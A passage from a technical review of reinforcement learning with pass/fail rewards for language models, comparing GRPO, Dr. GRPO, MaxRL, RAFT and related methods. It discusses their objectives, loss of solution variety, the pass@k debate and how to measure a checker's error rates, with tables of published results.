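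Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11 responses to get 95% of the update it would get from an unlimited number of responses, while a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 69. Using the same group size for all prompts therefore gives the hardest ones a smaller fraction of their full update.

Davis and Recht also show that increasing the small constant in GRPO's denominator brings its objective closer to plain p.

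### Dropping the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "difficulty bias". Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its spread. That returns the weight to 1 for every prompt and the objective to p. (A group of G responses scales the average update by (G − 1)/G, but it does so equally for all prompts, so the learning rate can absorb it.)

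Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update equals σ times the difference between the average s of the passes and the average s of the failures, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's pass/fail rewards. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its factor is σ² instead. In a group of eight, σ is 0.33 with one pass and 0.5 with an even split. The factor for the group with one pass is therefore 66% of the even group's under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

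On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that the division raises the share of total weight on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, and found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so it may not behave like this simulation.

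In practice, the division makes little difference to accuracy. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with RLOO, which also leaves out the division. GRPO averaged 47.1% and RLOO 46.2% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 57.4% and 57.0% on a 7-billion-parameter one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) reports 40.0% for GRPO and 39.0% for Dr. GRPO over seven sets of mathematics problems, but Dr. GRPO also changes how training averages over response length. In Li and colleagues' code experiments with the all-tests reward, RLOO was ahead by 0.4 points. Gaps this small could easily come from variation between runs.

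### Why repeated GRPO updates raise the pass rate

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied what policy GRPO reaches after many rounds. In each round, the current policy's pass probability determines the advantages, and the next policy exactly maximizes the average advantage minus β times the KL penalty.

The gap between the advantage of a pass and that of a failure is 1/√(p(1 − p) + ε), where ε is the small constant in the denominator. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of every passing response by one factor and that of every failing response by a smaller one. The odds of passing after round n are therefore

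p_n/(1 − p_n) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) × exp(1/(β√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε)))

where p_ref is the reference model's pass probability. The exponent is always positive, so the odds are higher than the reference model's after every round, including the first. Any value at which the process settles must also be higher.

For example, with p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the pass probability rises to 75% in the first round and then settles at 68%. With β = 5, it reaches 29% and settles at 28%. The pass probability can fall between rounds because the exponent is smallest when p is near one half.

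The result rests on several idealizations:

- The update has no clipping, and the KL penalty always refers to the starting model.
- ε is above zero, and p_ref is strictly between 0 and 1.
- The algorithm knows the true pass probability instead of estimating it from a group.
- The policy can represent any distribution, and every round finds the exact optimum.

Even then, Mroueh proves convergence only from starting points close enough to a stable value. In one example, with β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001, the sequence never settles. Another theorem allows for imperfect optimization, provided the total error stays small.

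Mroueh tested the theory by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. As predicted, the success rate hardly changed on prompts that the model never solved at the start. But the overall gain was far smaller than the idealized solution implies. The run used β = 0.1, which makes the exponent at least about 20, enough to raise a prompt's success rate from one in a million to above 99% in a single round. Real gradient steps achieve only a small part of that increase, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of training than for the size of the gain.

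The theorem also treats each prompt separately. In a real model, an update that helps one prompt can hurt another, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

### Aiming at log p directly

Idealized rejection sampling is expensive because a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 20 samples on average for every pass. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a cheaper approximation, MaxRL. It samples an ordinary group and divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation:

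A_i = (r_i − mean)/mean

These are the advantages of a pass and a failure in a group of eight:

| Passes | Mean subtracted only | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +7.00 / −1.00 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1.00 |

MaxRL gives a lone pass nearly three times GRPO's advantage, and it has much less to say about a prompt the policy already handles.

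The case for log p comes from its gradient, which equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Plain policy gradient keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps about as many terms as there are responses in the group, so a larger group reduces the noise and also changes the objective.

Tajwar and colleagues also argue that log p is the principled choice because it is what supervised learning maximizes. This argument works when a problem has one right answer and the reasoning is a hidden step toward it. Davis and Recht point out that when a problem has many correct responses, log p can no longer be read naturally as a likelihood. Programming tasks are an example, since many different programs can solve the same task.

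The experiments support MaxRL more persuasively than the principle behind it does. On image classification, where the exact log-likelihood can be computed, MaxRL with enough samples closely followed ordinary supervised training, while plain policy gradient barely improved. On mazes, a small transformer trained with 4 MaxRL rollouts per maze beat one trained with 128 RLOO rollouts, and one trained with 16 MaxRL rollouts beat one trained with 128 GRPO rollouts.

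The researchers then trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets. The headline gain of up to 20 times is a reduction in the number of samples the trained model needs to find a correct answer when a perfect checker picks it out. Single-attempt accuracy was similar or better.

MaxRL's advantage may take time to appear. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. Zheng (2026) explains in *RL2ML* why log p need not be best for a run of limited length. Zheng weights prompts by p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives plain policy gradient, γ = 1 gives log p, and higher values favor hard prompts even more. A larger γ gives more influence to groups with only one or two passing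 answers, whose updates are the noisiest, and to prompts that may improve slowly. The best γ depends on the test metric, how readily each prompt improves, and the noise. The argument is theoretical and uses a stylized example, so it doesn't tell a designer which γ to use.

Weighting rare passes heavily also makes training depend more on the checker's accuracy. If the checker wrongly passes 1% of failures, then on a prompt the policy solves 1% of the time, about half of the passes are false.

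### Learning from passes only

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) repeats rejection sampling, using the updated policy in each round. ReST-EM, the method from *Beyond Human Data*, runs a similar loop. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. The hidden variable here is the reasoning, as *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) explains. Filtering the samples finds reasoning that leads to the right answer, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce such reasoning.

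Whether such a method maximizes p or log p depends on how it combines passes from different prompts. If it averages over the passes for each prompt, it follows the log p weights above. If it pools all passes into one dataset, a prompt with eight passes counts eight times as much as a prompt with one, and the first update follows ∇p. RAFT's published loss pools the passes.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the failures contribute by comparing RAFT++ with Reinforce. RAFT++ is RAFT with the correction and clipping that PPO uses when it makes several updates from one batch. Reinforce is plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and −1 and the same clipping. The researchers trained two models on prompts from a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses per prompt. The scores are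 averages over three test sets.

| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ trained only on passing responses and came within a point of GRPO on both models, so passing responses alone were enough to get most of GRPO's improvement here. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but after about 100 iterations it slowed down as the policy's responses became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

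Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ although it used more data. Xiong and colleagues traced this to prompts on which all four responses fail. Reinforce makes all four less likely, with no passing response to make more likely, whereas GRPO gives them an advantage of zero. Removing those prompts improved Reinforce more than any other single change. Reinforce-Rej, in the last row of the table, also removes prompts on which all four responses pass. Adding the division by the standard deviation to Reinforce-Rej improved it little further.

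They conclude that GRPO works mainly because it ignores groups in which every answer failed. But in their own experiments, subtracting the group's mean, which also gives these groups an advantage of zero, didn't raise Reinforce's rewards when it was the only change. Filtering out these groups clearly helped Reinforce, but it can't be the whole explanation for GRPO's success.

### Learning from failures only

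In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight responses to each problem. One version learned only from passes and another only from failures.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
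| Passes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Passes at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

A model trained only on its failures gained 12.5 points on MATH, nearly as much as with GRPO, and avoided the drop in pass@256 that came with training on passes. On Qwen3-4B, training on failures alone raised MATH accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while training on passes alone brought no improvement.

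Zhu and colleagues explain this at the level of tokens. Suppose a model is choosing a number and gives "6" a probability of 50%, "7" 30% and "2" 15%. If it writes "6" and the response fails, the update lowers the probability of "6" and raises those of the alternatives, favoring the ones that were already more likely. If it writes "7" and the response passes, the update raises the probability of "7" and lowers those of all other tokens, including any that would also have led to a right answer. Penalties also barely change the probabilities of tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as ordinary grammar, and they stop once the model no longer fails.

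In Davis and Recht's analysis, rewarding passes with 1 and ignoring failures gives an average update of ∇p. Penalizing failures with −1 and ignoring passes also gives ∇p, because s averages to zero over all responses. The two versions therefore have the same objective, so their different results must come from something the average leaves out. One possible cause is sampling noise. A correct response that happens to be sampled becomes more likely, so the next batch is more likely to contain it again, and other correct responses become less likely. Another is that Zhu and colleagues made several updates from each batch, and the two averages are exactly equal only for the first.

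The success of training on failures alone seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that all-failed groups do harm. Prompt difficulty may explain the difference. Before training, Zhu and colleagues' model had a pass@8 of 88.4% on MATH, so only about 12% of its groups of eight would contain no pass. Xiong and colleagues ran their ablation on the Llama model, which started at 13.1% on their tests. At that pass rate, at least 57% of groups of four would contain no pass. Penalizing failures works when the model has good alternatives to shift toward, and a weak model may have few.

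Even failed responses can be worth imitating. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter base model on 19,000 responses that ended in wrong answers. The resulting model scored 31.7 points higher on AIME 2024 than the standard instruction-tuned version, and only 5% to 10% below a model trained on correct responses. The responses came from a dataset built with R1, a much stronger model, so a policy would probably gain less from imitating its own failures.

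GRPO penalizes all failures in a group equally, but *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that earlier research found models learn considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* describes ConSPO, which gives the largest penalties to the failures that the policy is most likely to produce. ConSPO averaged 44.4%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO, though it also scores responses differently and adds a margin between passes and failures.

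### What changes with graded rewards

Plain policy gradient also works with graded rewards. The average of r × s is then the gradient of the mean reward, so training maximizes the mean.

The derivation for GRPO fails for graded rewards. With only two reward values, the mean determines the variance, so dividing by the standard deviation is the same as multiplying by a function of the pass rate p. Graded rewards with the same mean can have different standard deviations. For example, if one prompt's scores are 0.59 or 0.61 equally often and another's are 0.3 or 0.9 equally often, both average 0.6, but GRPO gives the first a weight of 100 and the second a weight of 3.3.

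In general, GRPO on graded rewards doesn't follow the gradient of any fixed objective. Suppose a policy's mean reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the standard deviation is 0.1. GRPO divides changes in the mean by the standard deviation, so this counts as a gain of 1. Widening the standard deviation to 0.2 at the same mean counts as no change. Lowering the mean back to 0.5 then counts as a loss of only 0.5, and narrowing the standard deviation back to 0.1 counts as no change. The policy is back where it started with a net gain of 0.5, but the net change in a fixed objective would be zero.

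The log p objective requires an event that either happens or doesn't, and a graded reward has no such event. Dividing by the mean reward would, with enough samples, maximize the logarithm of the mean. But the result would depend on where the scale's zero is, since adding 1 to every score would change the weights. Tajwar and colleagues limit MaxRL to binary rewards for now, and TailRL extends it by treating every threshold as a separate event.

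Mroueh's formula also fails, because a single number no longer describes the policy. But under the same idealizations, the best policy still improves on the reference model. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's score, which raises the mean reward and the chance of exceeding each threshold that the reference model sometimes exceeds. With a pass/fail reward, all passing responses get the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same as in the reference model.

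## Keeping a learning signal and a variety of solutions

Pass/fail training can fail to explore in two ways that need different remedies. On very hard or very easy prompts, every response in a group may get the same verdict, which gives GRPO no learning signal. On other prompts, training reinforces the correct solutions that the policy sampled, and rarer correct solutions can disappear.

### Groups with no signal

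If each response passes independently with probability p, all N responses in a group get the same verdict with probability

p^N + (1 − p)^N

| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 32 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a 95% pass rate produces as many useless groups as one with a 5% pass rate.

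DAPO, the 2025 method with the gradual length penalty, discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the amount of signal per update steady, but the policy still has to generate the discarded responses. With eight responses per group and a 5% pass rate, it has to generate about three groups on average to get one usable group. At a 1% pass rate, it has to generate about 13. The policy also learns nothing from the discarded prompts, many of which it can't yet solve.

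Larger groups keep more of the hard prompts in training, but the compute they need grows in proportion to their size. They also don't produce more passes per response. At a 5% pass rate, 32 responses contain 1.6 passes on average, whether they belong to one prompt or to four. If the only goal is more usable groups, four groups of eight are better than one group of 32, because they yield 1.35 usable groups on average rather than 0.81.

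### Hints on hard problems

Neither remedy helps with a problem that the policy almost never solves. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) collected 595 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 attempts. They added the first 20% of a reference solution to each prompt, then 40%, and so on, until at least one of eight responses was correct.

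A model trained with hints may only learn to finish solutions that someone else has started. To prevent this, the method multiplies the update for each token by the token's probability without the hint, divided by its probability with the hint. Successes that depended on the hint then get less credit, and failures despite the hint are penalized more. Suppose the policy passes 1% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. If the correction is applied to whole responses, on average it multiplies the credit for a success by 0.02 and the penalty for a failure by 1.98.

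Without GRPO's division by the spread, the average update then equals the average without a hint, which is close to zero on a nearly impossible problem. The practical benefit may therefore depend on the code applying the correction token by token, which usually discounts successes less.

| Model size | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, corrected hints | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, corrected hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
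| 7B | 27.8% | 31.7% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| 3B | 23.5% | 25.2% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| 1.5B | 17.6% | 19.4% | 39.0% | 38.5% |

These are averages over three test sets, and about two thirds of the 7B model's pass@1 gain came from one of them, a set of Chinese exam questions. The comparison also favors hints as much as possible, because plain GRPO was trained only on problems that gave it almost no signal. Even with hints, the 7B model's pass@16 on the training problems reached only 14.8%, compared with 7.0% for plain GRPO and 4.7% before training.

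Sub-questions are a less direct form of help. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepare a chain of sub-questions for each problem, with answers available only to the checker. If fewer than half of the eight responses pass, the policy tries again, answering the sub-questions before the main problem. A sub-answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are also right. With three sub-questions, getting the first two right earns 0.33, getting all three right earns 0.5, and solving the main problem as well earns 1.

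This stage raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four test sets to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for pass/fail GRPO. It's unclear how much of the gain came from silent groups, because groups with one, two or three passes, which already had a signal, also got sub-questions. The gain fits the earlier finding that partial credit works when every successful solution has to go through the rewarded steps.

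### Graded scores inside each verdict

HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization) restores a signal without changing the prompts. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a verifier with a reward model in four steps:

1. **Check.** A rule-based verifier divides the group into passes and failures.
2. **Score.** A reward model for mathematics scores every response.
3. **Rescale.** The failures' scores are stretched or squeezed to run from −α to α, and the passes' scores to run from 1 − β to 1 + β. With both constants at 0.05, no failure earns more than 0.05 and no pass earns less than 0.95.
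4. **Weight.** Prompts on which the reward model's scores vary more get more weight, within limits of 0.5 and 2.

The reward model has much more influence when the answers in a group all pass or all fail. With four passes and four failures, its scores can change an advantage by only about 0.2. With eight failures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the narrow range of scores. If the scores are evenly spaced, the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53, however small α is. So the reward model alone determines the advantages in exactly the groups where the verifier can't correct its mistakes. In a group of eight passes, meaningless score differences can also make correct answers less likely, which is the problem Viswanathan and colleagues tried to remove.

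(The same division would cancel the weight in step 4, because the published formula multiplies all of a group's rewards by it. The weight can matter only if the code applies it after the division or doesn't divide.)

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on either 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, 2,000 with answers that are hard to check by rule, or an even mix of the two.

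| Training problems | Test answers | Verifier only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 56.1% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

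HERO did best in every row. With a second model, it beat verifier-only training by between 2.3 and 6.8 points.

Silent groups explain only part of this. The verifier also rejects many correct answers that are hard to check, and grading the failures ranks some of those answers above wrong ones. After training on easily checked problems, accuracy on one of the two hard-to-check tests was 62.2% with no graded scores, 65.2% with graded passes only, 68.4% with graded failures only and 73.2% with both.

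### Infinitely many best policies

Suppose a prompt has three passing responses. A policy earns an average reward of 1 whether it always writes the first one, writes each a third of the time, or mixes them in any other way. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a binary reward therefore has infinitely many best policies and does not favor a varied one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once a policy writes only correct responses, the reward no longer pushes it toward any particular mixture.

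A KL penalty breaks the tie. If β is the strength of the penalty and v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the ideal policy is

new probability = base probability × e^(v/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in Mroueh's analysis, every passing response gets the same factor. In one of Dymetman's examples, the base model gives three passing responses probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and fails the other 50% of the time. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches 20%, 44% and 36%. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because it is what remains of the base model after removing the failures.

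The ideal policy adds no solutions that the base model couldn't already produce. If the base model passes a prompt half the time, no response can become more than twice as likely, so a correct approach with a probability of one in a million stays extremely rare. The ideal policy's pass rate is at least the base model's on every prompt, so its pass@k is at least as high for every k. If a trained model's pass@k falls below its base model's, training must have departed from this ideal.

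### Why training loses rare solutions

One reason is that the policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman built a tiny example in which a three-token sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it can't learn the rule. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of the nine passing sequences. Weakening the penalty led to collapse, when it should have brought the policy closer to the filtered model. Real language models are far more flexible, so the example shows a possible mechanism but not how strong it is in practice. Many RLVR runs use no KL penalty, so from the start nothing breaks the tie between policies that always pass.

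Small groups are another reason. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a rare correct solution. If the policy passes with probability μ, and writes the rare solution with probability τ, this happens with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance of missing the rare solution. The other two exclude groups in which every response passes or every response fails. An update on one of the remaining groups can make the sampled passes more likely, partly by making correct solutions that the group missed less likely. The total pass rate can therefore rise while a rare solution becomes rarer.

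The second column below gives the formula's result for a prompt with μ = 50% and τ = 5%. The other columns give the averages on six mathematics tests after Plyusov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare solution | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 66% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
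| 16 | 44% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Training does the most damage at intermediate group sizes, which many designers use, because very small groups often produce no update and large groups usually include the rare solution. The untrained model had a pass@256 of 70.5%. Training with groups of eight lowered it by 6 points, while training with groups of two raised it. The formula predicts a dip at intermediate sizes, but not the size at which it occurs for a real model.

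The researchers' remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − pass rate)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5, so that the policy changes less on prompts it already solves. With groups of eight, this raised pass@256 to 70.3% and pass@1 to 38.6%. Lowering the learning rate to match the smaller updates, without F-GRPO, gave 69.2% and 37.8%, so most of the recovery in this case seems to come from changing the policy less. F-GRPO raised pass@256 in all nine combinations of model and algorithm tested on mathematics, by 3.9 points on average.

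### How narrowing lowers pass@k

Pass@k on a prompt depends only on the policy's pass rate on that prompt. If a policy goes from producing ten different correct solutions to producing only one, and passes more often as a result, its pass@k on that prompt rises. Average pass@k across prompts can then fall only if the pass rate falls on some other prompt.

This can happen when prompts share methods, as in the model that *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes. Suppose method A solves 90% of prompts, method B solves the other 10%, and the policy can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If it uses A 80% of the time and B otherwise, its pass@1 is 74% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises the use of A to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to 90% but pass@256 falls to 92%.

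Plyusov and colleagues confirmed that pass@k can fall even when a model loses no alternative solutions to the same prompt. They trained a small model on mazes with only one accepted path each, and GRPO still lowered pass@k at large k. A designer who cares about variety should therefore measure both pass@k and the number of distinct solutions.

### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, started the debate. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that all of the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models.

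Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked results on individual questions, giving models up to thousands of attempts at each. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed 175 that its base model did solve. All eight trained models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained, although the two 14-billion-parameter models lost only 23 each and gained 8 and 16.

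Sampling luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain 175 against 48. But the raw counts exaggerate the imbalance. The base model had solved 2,563 questions and missed 841, so ProRL lost 7% of what it could lose and gained 6% of what it could gain. (The missed questions were presumably harder, which makes the gains more impressive.)

The strongest objection is that a base model can pass by lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. A base model with more varied wrong answers gets more of these accidental passes. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 reply in which a response counts only if its reasoning is also correct, and by that measure RLVR looks better. Guessing is a weaker explanation for code, where a random program almost never passes a test suite,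 and ProRL's first version also lost more coding questions than it gained.

Other replies accept the pattern but deny that it is a fixed limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR stays within the base model's limits because problems without a correct rollout provide nothing to reinforce, and that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome those limits. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that a crossover reflects how training redistributes probability across prompts, not an absolute limit. Wu and colleagues also found tasks, including one kind of graph coloring, on which ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried.

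Longer training can also reduce the variety of solutions a model finds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wu and colleagues saw the same trend in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained the ability to solve 13 and lost the ability to solve 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Stopping when pass@1 levels off is therefore a simple way to limit this loss.

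Pass/fail training often makes a model worse at large k, especially when it runs too long, but that doesn't prove the claim that started the debate, that such training can't teach a model anything new. Someone who has a reliable checker and can run hundreds of attempts will solve fewer problems after this training, while a user who reads a single answer mostly benefits.

### Training on pass@k itself

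If large k matters, the designer can train for it directly. One way is to base the credit for a pass on how likely it is to be the only pass among k responses. With eight responses and k = 4, the credit is the chance that three others, picked at random from the group, all fail. A lone pass earns 1, each of two passes earns 0.57, and each of four earns 0.11. With six or more passes, the credit is 0 because at most two responses fail.

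In the example with two methods, the policy with the best pass@1 always uses A, and its pass@1 is 90%. The policy with the best pass@8 uses A 58% of the time and B 42%. It solves nearly every prompt within eight attempts, but its pass@1 is only 56%. A policy that learned which method each prompt needs would avoid this trade-off.

Training on pass@k still leaves the best policies tied on a single prompt, because a policy that always writes the same correct response also has a pass@k of 1. It also doesn't help when a group contains no pass. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies how to compute advantages for a related goal, the best score among K responses, which also makes sense for graded rewards.

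*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) instead trains toward the filtered model, with a setting that trades correctness against variety. When the setting favors correctness, the models match or exceed other reinforcement learning methods on accuracy. They keep much more of the base model's variety when it favors variety, and still pass more often than the base model does. The evidence comes mainly from formal proofs in Lean with one base model.

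### Whether graded rewards preserve variety

In theory, a graded reward preserves less variety among correct responses than a pass/fail reward. If one response scores highest, the best policy without a KL penalty produces only that response. With a penalty of β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability of a correct response that scores 0.95 by a factor 7.4 times as large as for one that scores 0.85. Under a pass/fail reward, the two factors would be equal.

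Graded rewards may help on hard prompts by reinforcing promising attempts before any response passes. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* cites a 2026 result in which graded rewards rescued rare base-model behaviors that pass/fail rewards did not.

There is little direct evidence on whether graded rewards reduce the variety of solutions. Li and colleagues found that pass-rate rewards for code slightly lowered pass@16. Liu and colleagues report that credit for sub-questions did not reduce pass@128, but their second training stage, in which a judge grades the reasoning of correct responses only, lowered results slightly on one AIME set. Tao and colleagues give only single-attempt accuracy for HERO, so we don't know whether ranking correct answers with a reward model reduces their variety. A test would train the same starting model twice, once with plain verdicts and once with graded scores within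 each verdict, then compare pass@256 and the number of distinct correct methods at equal pass@1.

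## Measuring the checker's errors before training

The updates described so far treat every verdict as correct, but checkers pass some wrong responses and fail some right ones. A designer can estimate both error rates before training by having people grade a few hundred of the policy's responses. If the errors are random, these rates show how much of the reward signal is left. But training can fail completely, even when both rates are low, if the errors follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce.

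### Counting errors on the policy's own outputs

Suppose people grade 250 responses from the policy, each to a different training prompt, without seeing the checker's verdicts.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passes | 90 | 30 |
| Checker fails | 10 | 120 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that pass, which here is 90/100, or 0.9. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that pass, which here is 30/150, or 0.2.

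Dividing the false passes by all passes is an easy mistake when measuring the checker's errors. The result, 25% here (30 of 120), also depends on how often the policy solves the prompt. It would be 81% on a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time.

Cases where the checker returns no verdict need a separate count. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran 80 faulty tool calls through jsonschema, an open-source validator. It accepted none of them, but it also could not parse any of them, so the test didn't show how well it catches errors. The set contained no correct calls, so the test couldn't measure a false-negative rate either.

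Many prompts with one response each make a better sample than a few prompts with many. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group. With correlation ρ, k responses carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

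independent ones, so eight responses count as 1.7. Part of the correlation may only mean that some prompts are harder than others, but the sample shrinks either way.

The responses used to measure the checker's errors should come from the policy about to enter training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

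### The signal that survives random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. A right response then earns the true-positive rate (TPR) on average, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate (FPR). The gap between them is

J = TPR − FPR

which statisticians call Youden's index. In the example, J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With 250 independent responses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.79. If the responses had come in groups of eight with Xin's correlation, it would run from roughly 0.51 to 0.89.

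Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Its average reward is

E[r] = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + J × p

Training can't change the first term, so the gradient of the average reward is J times the gradient of p. Plain policy gradient still moves in the right direction on average, but each step is only 70% as large.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the checker's errors change that standard deviation. The share of responses that pass is q = FPR + J × p. In a large group, the average advantage of a right response is J/√(q(1 − q)) higher than that of a wrong one.

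| True pass rate p | Advantage gap, perfect checker | Advantage gap, TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.2 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |

The loss is largest on hard prompts, where GRPO gives extra weight to rare passes and false positives remove most of that weight by making passes common.

### Learning above, at and below J = 0

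*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how J affects a whole training run. In this model, wrong answers die out when J is positive, right answers die out when J is negative, and nothing changes on average when J is zero. As long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Each run used 1,410 steps, groups of eight and no KL penalty, and each figure averages five runs. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

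| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
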